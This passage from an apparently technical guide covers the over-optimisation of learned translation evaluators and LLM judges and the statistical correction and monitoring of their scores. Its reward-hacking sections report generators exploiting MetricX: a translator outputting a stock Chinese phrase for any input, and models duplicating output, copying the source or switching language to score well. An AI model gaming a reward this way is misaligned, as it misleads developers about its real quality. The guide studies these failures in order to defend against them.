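choose the y that maximises (1/n) Σ u(y, yⱼ)

where u is an evaluator that compares two translations and the yⱼ are the candidates. Take three candidates for the sentence about the board. The first says "postponed until Friday", the second "put off to Friday" and the third "postponed until Monday". If the evaluator scores the first and second as 0.90 alike, the first and third as 0.85 and the second and third as 0.60, the averages over the other candidates are 0.88, 0.75 and 0.73, and the first wins. An isolated piece of nonsense is unlikely to win this contest, because it resembles nothing else. But the method inherits whatever the evaluator overlooks. Here "Monday" cost the third candidate very little, and if most of the candidates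 had said "Monday", the wrong day would probably have won.

Reinforcement learning goes further than either because it changes the generator. A common version, GRPO, samples several outputs for each input and gives each one an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven translations score −3 on a scale where 0 is perfect, and the eighth exploits a flaw in the evaluation model and scores 0. The eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. Training then makes outputs like the eighth more common in the next round. An exploit that first appears in one output in a thousand can become the generator's normal behaviour.

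### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring how quality changes as optimisation increases requires a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised a generator against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

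They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which records how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the original. If the optimised generator were exactly twice as likely as the original to produce each output it now produces, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n it has a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

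- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of optimising and the second is the growing cost of exploiting errors. Here is an invented case for best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.5, so that the true gain is d(1 − 0.5d):

| n | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
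| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | −0.14 |

The best number of candidates is about six, and beyond roughly 150 the selected answer is worse on average than a random one. The evaluator's own score doesn't show this decline. In the experiments it rose roughly in proportion to d, and at that rate its gain at n = 64 would be more than twice its gain at n = 4, while the true gain would have fallen by more than half. The constants here are chosen to make the peak come early. Real reward models can peak much later, and Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates.

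The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four times as much data helped a lot, but going over the same data four times made no difference. Surprisingly, a larger generator didn't exploit the reward model any sooner, since generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence.

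The gold model is the main weakness of this evidence. It belongs to the same family as the models it tests and probably misses some of the same flaws, which people would catch. People may therefore notice a decline sooner than the curves show.

Later work has found similar curves in training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the generator directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Length was one of the shortcuts, and smaller models relied on it more. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse, so other shortcuts evidently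 remained.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They derived an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation brings no gain. Tests of the law's form used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

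Logarithms grow slowly, so extra data helps little. Ten times as many comparisons raise the supportable divergence by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many candidates. If pM goes from 100 to 1,000, the limit on the gain rises by only about 20%. The law describes how the limit should grow with the data, but a developer can't use it to calculate the limit, because p is unknown in practice. The experiment again involves no people.

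### Reward hacking in translation

Translation researchers have seen generators exploit flaws in learned evaluators, which they call reward hacking. Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, trained a system to translate speech while the speaker is still talking, with MetricX-24 as the reward for quality. One version learned to output the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." in response to almost any input. As a translation of "There is a technique element too", this received a nearly perfect score of −0.53 on a scale from −25 to 0.

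This happened because MetricX overrated the nonsense and the software that split the output into sentences matched each one to some reference sentence, however unrelated. Ouyang and colleagues switched to software that can leave a sentence unmatched, and gave unmatched sentences the worst possible score.

In one comparison, the repaired training raised MetricX from −4.52 to −3.21 and COMET from 0.73 to 0.82, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 43.4. Because a fall in BLEU might only mean freer wording, Ouyang and colleagues also had Gemini judge the translations, and concluded that its judgments supported the suspicion of reward hacking. Yet when people compared systems trained on four different rewards, they liked the MetricX version best, so the best available reward can still be one that training exploits.

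Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, aimed to improve translation into languages with few existing translations to learn from. They had only untranslated text, so the reward had to work without references. They first used MetricX-24 alone, which failed in several ways. A very small model learned to write its translation twice, apparently because MetricX accepts an optional reference and treated the second copy as that reference. Larger models drifted into the wrong language or repeated the source, and MetricX gave the repeated source a perfect score.

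Their repaired reward has three parts:

1. Language-identification software checks the output. If the language is wrong, the reward is −25 and nothing else counts.
2. Otherwise, MetricX gives its usual score from −25 to 0.
3. A word-matching score, from 0 to 1, is multiplied by 20 and added. Software pairs source words with translation words of similar meaning, then computes an F1 from the share of each text that has a partner. Extra content lowers one share and missing content lowers the other.

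The second and third parts also had weaknesses. Word matching rewards copying words from the source, which encourages text that mixes two languages. The language check often missed such mixtures, so Liu and colleagues added a tool that finds and masks the foreign passages before the other checks run.

The table shows how each reward affected the same 8-billion-parameter model. Quality scores are averages for translation from a group of widely used languages. The version of xCOMET used here gives the lowest score to output in the wrong language.

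| Reward used in training | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

References averaged 62 tokens. The third row is the most instructive because the failure is no longer obvious. The xCOMET score is clearly higher than the starting model's, while the BLEU score is lower. xCOMET was trained on much the same kind of ratings as MetricX, so its higher score is weak evidence of improvement. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in BLEU to translations that contain too much.

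Human raters also compared the final model's translations with the starting model's. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new translation in 42% of cases, found the two equal in 34% and preferred the old one in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. This is good evidence that training with the repaired reward improved translation for these two language pairs. It doesn't show how much the word-matching part contributed, because the raters didn't compare the final model with the one in the third row.

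### Metric-tuned systems at WMT

These failures also affect anyone who uses the evaluator to compare systems. When Lavie and colleagues left out the WMT systems likely to have been tuned to metrics, mainly general language models and public translation services remained. COMET-22 was not the only evaluator whose agreement with people then rose:

| Evaluator | Agreement on all systems | Agreement without systems likely to be metric-tuned |
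|---|---|---|
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Removing systems also changes how hard the remaining ones are to rank, but that should have affected BLEU and GPT-4.1 too, and their results barely changed. Tuning is therefore the likelier explanation for COMET-22's gain. The sentinel gained more than any other evaluator, although hardly anyone would tune a system to it. This suggests that the tuned systems had learned to produce text that looks good on its own but that people rated less highly when they checked it against the source.

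### Keeping optimisation within bounds

**Testing with a separate evaluator** is the easiest protection. Lavie and colleagues advise against comparing versions of a system with any metric used in its training. The test evaluator should also work in a different way, for example a prompted judge or an overlap metric to check a learned evaluator. Choosing a metric with a different name isn't enough, as xCOMET's scores for the MetricX-trained model show.

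WMT's automatic ranking for English to Czech provides an example of such a check. A system called Laniqo had the second-highest xCOMET score, but GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, ranked at least 29 other systems above it. Tuning to learned metrics would produce this pattern, though the scores alone can't prove that it did. Prompted judges won't stay independent for ever, either. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* notes that some entrants had already trained on a prompted judge of the kind used in the ranking.

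**Ensembles** combine several evaluators in the hope that a hole in one is not a hole in the others. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. How much they help depends on how far the evaluators' errors are shared. If k evaluators each have errors with a standard deviation of s, and any two have errors that correlate at ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

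s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging four evaluators that each have an error of 10 points cuts the error to 5 if their errors are independent, but only to 9.2 if the errors correlate at 0.8. WMT's organisers say the high correlation between different learned metrics' scores is one reason why combining metrics didn't fully protect their ranking. Taking the lowest score protects better than averaging against outputs that exploit a weakness in some of the evaluators. An output that scores 90, 88 and 30 averages 69, but its lowest score is a clear warning. However, one evaluator's mistake can then give a good output a low score.

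**Limits on optimisation** keep the generator close to where it started, where the evaluator is more reliable. The usual method in reinforcement learning is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the generator's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better quality for a given divergence, though they warn that results might differ in other settings. A weak penalty may not help. Liu and colleagues used a weak penalty in all their training, and the model rewarded by MetricX alone still wrote in the wrong language 92% of the time. A hard rule, such as their language check, works much better than a general limit for faults that software can recognise reliably.

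With best-of-n, the limit is n. Someone has to find where human ratings peak, and the evaluator's score can't be used for this because it keeps rising past that point.

**Fresh ratings** are the only remedy that measures the peak directly. A team can save the generator at several stages of training, or keep the outputs selected at several values of n, and ask people to compare each with the starting point. With 400 independent comparisons, a preference rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points, which is narrow enough to detect a decline as large as the one in the invented table but not a small one. The raters need to see the source, or they may reward fluent text that drifts from it, as the evaluator does.

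Developers can also train the next version of the evaluator on the same ratings, giving it examples of outputs that the last version scored too highly. Optimising against the new version may exploit new errors, so they have to repeat the comparisons after each round, using outputs from the latest generator and ratings that neither model has trained on.

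## Correcting and monitoring scores in use

Gao and colleagues use a small random sample of human ratings to correct the score gap between two systems. The same correction works for one system's average score. A team has to keep collecting such samples because the generators, the texts and sometimes the evaluator will change.

### Correcting an average

Suppose an evaluator scores 10,000 translations from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.72. People rate another 200 translations, drawn at random from the same work, and their scores average 0.05 lower than the evaluator's scores for those 200. The best estimate of the average human score for the whole batch is then 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67.

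Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the basic formula for an automatic rater and an expert annotator:

estimate = (1/N) Σ eⱼ + (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − eᵢ)

The first sum covers the N outputs that only the evaluator scored. The second covers the n outputs that have both a human score h and an evaluator score e. The evaluator's bias enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels on average. The variance of the estimate is

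Var(e)/N + Var(h − e)/n

If the standard deviation is 0.25 for the evaluator's scores and 0.20 for the differences between human and evaluator scores, the variance of the corrected mean is 0.25²/10,000 + 0.20²/200 = 0.000206, which gives a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.70. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the mean of the 200 human ratings alone would have a variance of 0.30²/200 = 0.00045. Without the evaluator, people would have to rate about 436 outputs to get the same precision as the corrected mean. Scoring more outputs automatically would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only match the precision of 450 human ratings.

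A poor evaluator can make the estimate worse. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.35, the 200 ratings would do the work of only 145. The usual remedy is to give the evaluator a weight λ:

estimate = average h + λ × (average e on unrated outputs − average e on rated outputs)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the evaluator, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value is Cov(h, e) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(e)), which is 0.88 in the first example and raises the 436 to 446. With the best λ, the estimate is always at least as precise as one from human ratings alone. But the team has to estimate λ from the same few ratings, which can make the interval too narrow.

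Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT data. They took the full set of human ratings as the truth, hid most of them and tried to recover the differences between systems. The 95% intervals computed from the prompted judge GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. Even BLEU made the intervals narrower, though MetricX helped much more.

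When comparing two systems, it is usually better to have people rate both on the same inputs. Using different inputs raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With few ratings, the standard significance test gave false positives too often, so Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test for such cases.

The evaluator's scores can also guide which outputs people rate. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divided the outputs into groups, sampled each group separately and got considerably narrower intervals. Suppose the differences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.10 for the 80% of outputs with high scores and 0.40 for the other 20%, with the same average in both groups. The overall standard deviation is still 0.20. With simple random sampling,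 about 160 of the 200 ratings would fall in the group where the evaluator is already reliable. If people instead rate 100 outputs from each group and the team weights the two results 80 to 20, the estimate is as precise as one from about 670 ratings.

A team rarely knows these standard deviations in advance, so the real gain will usually be smaller. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) still recommends starting with this kind of sampling, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result after accounting for their full cost. The team should also settle the sampling plan before it sees any ratings, because most versions of the method assume this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a separate version for projects in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

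### How many ratings an evaluator can save

If ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic scores, the correction can multiply the effective number of human ratings by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example ρ is 0.75, so the limit is 2.3. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that no other unbiased method can beat this limit when every score is either right or wrong and people rate a random sample. They also showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the human ratings.

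If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge is right about 90% of its answers, whether correct or wrong, then 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. The judge flags 90 of those, but also 90 of the 900 correct ones, so half of its flags are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.39 and the limit is 1.64, so 200 human ratings combined with the judge's scores can give an estimate at most as precise as 328 human ratings alone.

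High agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human ratings a team needs. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce that number at all. Neither would a judge that flagged a random 10% of answers. Its average would be correct, but the team would still need human ratings to confirm that.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real models on a multiple-choice test, MMLU, and a chatbot test, MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the limit stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. They report that earlier projects rarely gained more than 50% in effective sample size, and that a 2018 attempt with the automatic metrics of the time gained about 10%.

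The factor of two applies to tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle quadruple the effective number of human ratings. Dorner and colleagues say larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. A learned evaluator for translation might qualify, but its developer should measure ρ on current outputs before collecting fewer human ratings.

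### Reusing one correction for several generators

Collecting 200 ratings for every generator is expensive, so a team may want to measure the correction once and reuse it. If the correction is a subtraction, reusing it doesn't help compare generators, because taking 0.05 off every average leaves the gaps between them unchanged, including any part of a gap that comes from the evaluator's bias.

Other corrections can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing:

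corrected accuracy = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The denominator of the correction formula is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that approves correct and wrong answers equally often.

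Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time. The judge approves 90% of the correct answers from either model. It rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 50% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent. It therefore approves 69% of A's answers and 78% of B's. If a team measures the judge on A's answers, it gets J = 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The formula then gives the right accuracy for A, (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7 = 70%, but gives (0.78 − 0.2)/0.7 = 83% for B. The correction widens the false gap between the models from 9 points to 13, because dividing by J magnifies the error.

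Fiedler found a more extreme case on MMLU-Pro biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen before correction and 33.0 points lower after the shared correction (95% interval 19 to 49). With a second judge, the corrected scores also wrongly placed Gemma behind, by 21.8 points. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

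Prediction-powered estimates with separate ratings for each model put Gemma ahead by about 14 points, roughly three times the true lead. No method worked well with a judge this poor. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its uncertainty. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead.

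### What a panel of judges is worth

Adding LLM judges looks like a cheaper alternative to hiring more human raters. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 language models with large groups of people on three tasks about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. Each sentence pair had enough human labels to show how opinion was divided.

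They measured the panel's value as the number of randomly chosen people whose average answer would have the same expected squared error. If 60%, 30% and 10% of people choose the three labels for a pair, one person's answer has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and the average of m people's answers has 0.54/m. A panel that splits 90%, 10% and 0% on that pair has a squared error of 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, so it is worth 0.54/0.14 ≈ 3.9 people.

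On average, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Under other definitions, the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes when only agreement with a single correct label counted, and 4.2 to 6.5 people by a measure of how varied the judges' errors were. The measure of error variety is the least useful for scoring, because a panel can make varied errors and still have an average far from people's.

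The value is low because the judges share many of their errors. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people, hardly more than the first 32 judges are worth.

Choosing judges that differ helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models that were weaker on their own but less redundant. This raised the variety measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The accuracy gains are small, so a team should confirm them on new items. The tasks involved choosing labels rather than rating generated text, so the figure of two to four people may not apply to rating text. To measure how much a panel helps for its own purpose, a team can use the panel's average as e in the correction formula and see how much the interval narrows.

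### Intervals for single outputs

The interval of 0.64 to 0.70 in the first example is for an average. A single score is far less certain, and conformal prediction is a simple way to work out by how much. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, applied it to COMET. The basic version for a 90% interval works like this:

1. People rate n outputs that the evaluator was not trained on.
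2. For each one, compute the size of the error, |h − e|, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, and call it q. With 200 ratings it is the 181st.
4. Give every new output the interval e − q to e + q.

With differences like those in the translation example, q would be about 0.34, so an output that scores 0.60 would get an interval of 0.26 to 0.94. That interval is 0.68 wide, compared with 0.06 for the average. The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. It guarantees that the intervals contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average, provided the rated and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that nothing about their order or origin distinguishes them. The "human score" is whatever kind of score the team collected, so intervals based on single ratings must also allow for the noise in a single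 rating.

A fixed q gives easy and hard outputs the same margin. Zerva and Martins instead divided each error by an estimate of COMET's uncertainty about that translation, and multiplied q by a translation's own estimate when building its interval. They tried several ways of estimating the uncertainty. Intervals meant to cover 90% of human scores covered between 24% and 86% before the conformal step, and 90% to 91% after it.

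The corrected intervals were 2.3 to 3.1 units wide on average, on a scale where each rater's scores had a standard deviation of 1. An interval that ignored COMET would be about 3.3 units wide if the human scores were normally distributed with that standard deviation. Results for summaries are similar. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several conformal methods on SummEval's coherence scores, which run from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the methods that reached 90% coverage needed intervals about 2.9 points wide, out of a possible 4.

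The guarantee holds only on average across all outputs, so coverage can be lower for some kinds. With one of Zerva and Martins's methods, coverage ranged from 81% for Tamil to English to 98% for English to Chinese. Computing a separate q for each language pair brought coverage close to 90% for every pair. For translations that people had rated very low, coverage fell below 50%, and this was harder to fix because nobody knows in advance which new translations people will rate low. Grouping by predicted quality helped, but coverage stayed well below the target for the worst translations, which a publisher most needs to catch.

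The guarantee fails if the material changes, because new outputs are then no longer exchangeable with the rated ones. Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, confirmed that the method needs exchangeable data to work best. If the errors in the example became twice as variable, the intervals of ±0.34 would cover about 60% of human scores instead of 90%. The intervals would look the same, so only new human ratings would reveal the problem.

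### When to send an output to a person

A cautious rule is to let the evaluator decide only when the whole interval is on one side of the publication threshold. If the threshold is 0.80 and the margin is 0.34, the evaluator can reject anything that scores below 0.46. It can't accept anything, because the interval for even a perfect score of 1 extends down to 0.66.

Most publishers need to know that few of their published outputs are bad, but don't need certainty about each one. A team can set a limit of, say, 10% bad outputs and test cut-off scores on rated data, from the strictest to the most permissive. A cut-off passes if the upper confidence bound on the share of bad outputs among those accepted is below 10%. The team stops at the first failure, uses the last cut-off that passed, and sends outputs that score below it to a person. If people find 18 bad outputs among 300 accepted ones,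 the 90% upper bound is about 8%, so the cut-off passes. If they find 3 among 50, the share is the same, but the bound is about 13%, so the cut-off fails.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rule with small language models that choose from fixed lists of options. The models answered when a learned estimate of the risk was low and otherwise abstained. The aim was to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers given, on test material that differed from the calibration data in subject, label frequencies or the options offered. The error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. It did so in 9 to 14 tests when the models instead answered whenever a conformal set contained a single option, partly because a conformal guarantee covers how often the set contains the right answer, not the error rate among the cases the model chooses to answer. Saeed and colleagues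 note that no method can guarantee an error rate under an unseen shift.

When people rate only the doubtful outputs, their ratings don't come from a random sample, so using them in the correction formula would bias the average. The team needs a separate random sample that includes outputs the evaluator was confident about. Comparisons between generators should also include the doubtful outputs, as Dorner and colleagues point out, because one generator may produce more of them than another.

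### When the evaluator changes

An evaluator that a team stores and runs itself stays the same until someone retrains it, but a prompted judge can change whenever its provider releases a new version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

| Update | Average change in score | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Main effect |
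|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations higher | 37% | Offset |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly zero | 39% | Different order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 93% of scores identical |

A constant offset is easy to correct. If the new version scores everything 5 points higher, the team can subtract 5 or move its threshold. A change in how outputs are ranked is harder to correct. If the old version gave two proposals 70 and the new version gives one 60 and the other 80, no formula can convert the same old score into both new ones. The team has to rescore the old outputs with the new version or keep using the old version.

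Gemma's average score changed little, but the new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. This may well be an improvement, but old and new scores aren't comparable. The new Mistral version was worse because it gave almost all proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each. Recalibration can't restore distinctions that the scores no longer contain, so Zhang and Yang advise against using such a version at all. The same Mistral version didn't have this problem on a set of code reviews, so a team has to test a new version on its own material.

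Some reordering happens even when the same version scores the proposals twice. Zhang and Yang measured this and found that every update changed the order more than a repeat run did. Qwen's update changed the top 30% by 12 percentage points more than a repeat run, so treating that update as a pure offset is a simplification.

One proposal is to test a new version of the judge on a fixed set of items before using it, which took about 200 calls to the judge. The test checks first whether the scores still separate good items from bad, then whether the order has changed by more than repeat runs would explain, and last whether only the level has moved. In a trial on the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test correctly indicated an offset but underestimated its size. The new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the fixed items and 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. Recalibrating with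 the fixed items cut disagreement about which proposals passed a threshold from 33% to 19%. Because the fixed items can understate an offset, a team should also measure it on a random sample of current work.

### A monitoring routine

The numbers below are for the translation service in the first example and would need adjusting for other evaluators.

1. Freeze the evaluator, including its weights, prompt, settings and any software that splits or cleans the text, and store the version with every score. For a hosted judge, request a dated version and keep the raw replies.
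2. Build an anchor set of 100 or more outputs from real work, with several human ratings each. Add some known failures, such as empty outputs and text in the wrong language. Never train on any of it.
3. Rescore the anchors every week. An evaluator run locally should give virtually identical scores. For a hosted judge, compare any change with the difference between two runs on the same day.
4. Each month, have people rate 200 outputs drawn at random, with enough from every generator that the team plans to compare. At ESA's 34 seconds per segment, this takes about two hours. The change in the average error from one month to the next then has a 95% margin of about ±0.04.
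5. Mix 20 or 30 anchors into each month's batch without telling the raters. If their ratings of the anchors move, the human standard has changed and the evaluator may be fine.
6. Watch the unrated outputs too, for changes in the spread of scores, the length of the texts and the disagreement between two evaluators.

Anchors can reveal a change in the evaluator but not in the incoming texts, so the monthly ratings are necessary. Automatic checks on unrated outputs can give an earlier warning. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each label with the usual frequencies, and in their tests this detected 95% to 99% of the changes in label frequency that other detectors missed. An evaluator can be checked similarly by comparing the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one. But scores may also rise because the generator has improved, so an alarm should lead to more human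 ratings, not to an automatic correction.

| Sign | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor scores change by more than repeat runs explain | New software, settings or hosted version | Stop using new scores until the team finds the cause |
| The average error moves by more than 0.04, but agreement on order holds | Offset | Update the correction, thresholds and intervals |
| The average error moves for only one generator | Bias for or against that generator | Correct each generator separately |
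| 90% intervals contain 168 or fewer of 200 human scores | Larger errors on current material | Recompute the intervals and send more outputs to people |
| Agreement on order falls while agreement between people holds | New generators or subjects | Retrain on recent ratings |
| Over half the scores are identical, or known failures get high scores | Lost resolution or a serious gap | Withdraw the evaluator from this use |

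The limit of 168 allows for chance variation in both the 200 new ratings and the 200 used to set the intervals. Even so, a team that runs six independent checks a month, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will see at least one false alarm in about a quarter of months. Repeating a borderline check on a new sample costs much less than retraining.

Retraining on newer outputs usually helps when an evaluation model has become less accurate because generators have improved. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 1 to 6 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by up to 8 points. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers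 gave the best balance between old and new generators. The labels came from known solutions rather than human ratings, so the size of the effect may differ for a model that judges quality.

A retrained evaluator should replace the old one only if it does better on ratings that neither has trained on. Saeed and colleagues accepted an update if the new version was right in significantly more of the cases where the two versions differed and lost no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on older material. If only the new version is right on 24 outputs and only the old one on 12, a one-sided sign test gives p = 0.03, below their limit of 0.10. With the larger of their two Qwen models, this strict test rejected some useful updates and left accuracy 0.4 to 1.4 points below that of simpler methods.

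After replacing the evaluator, the team should score the anchors and the last few months' outputs with the new version, measure a new correction, and start a new series of averages. Otherwise, the change of evaluator will look like a change in translation quality in the records.
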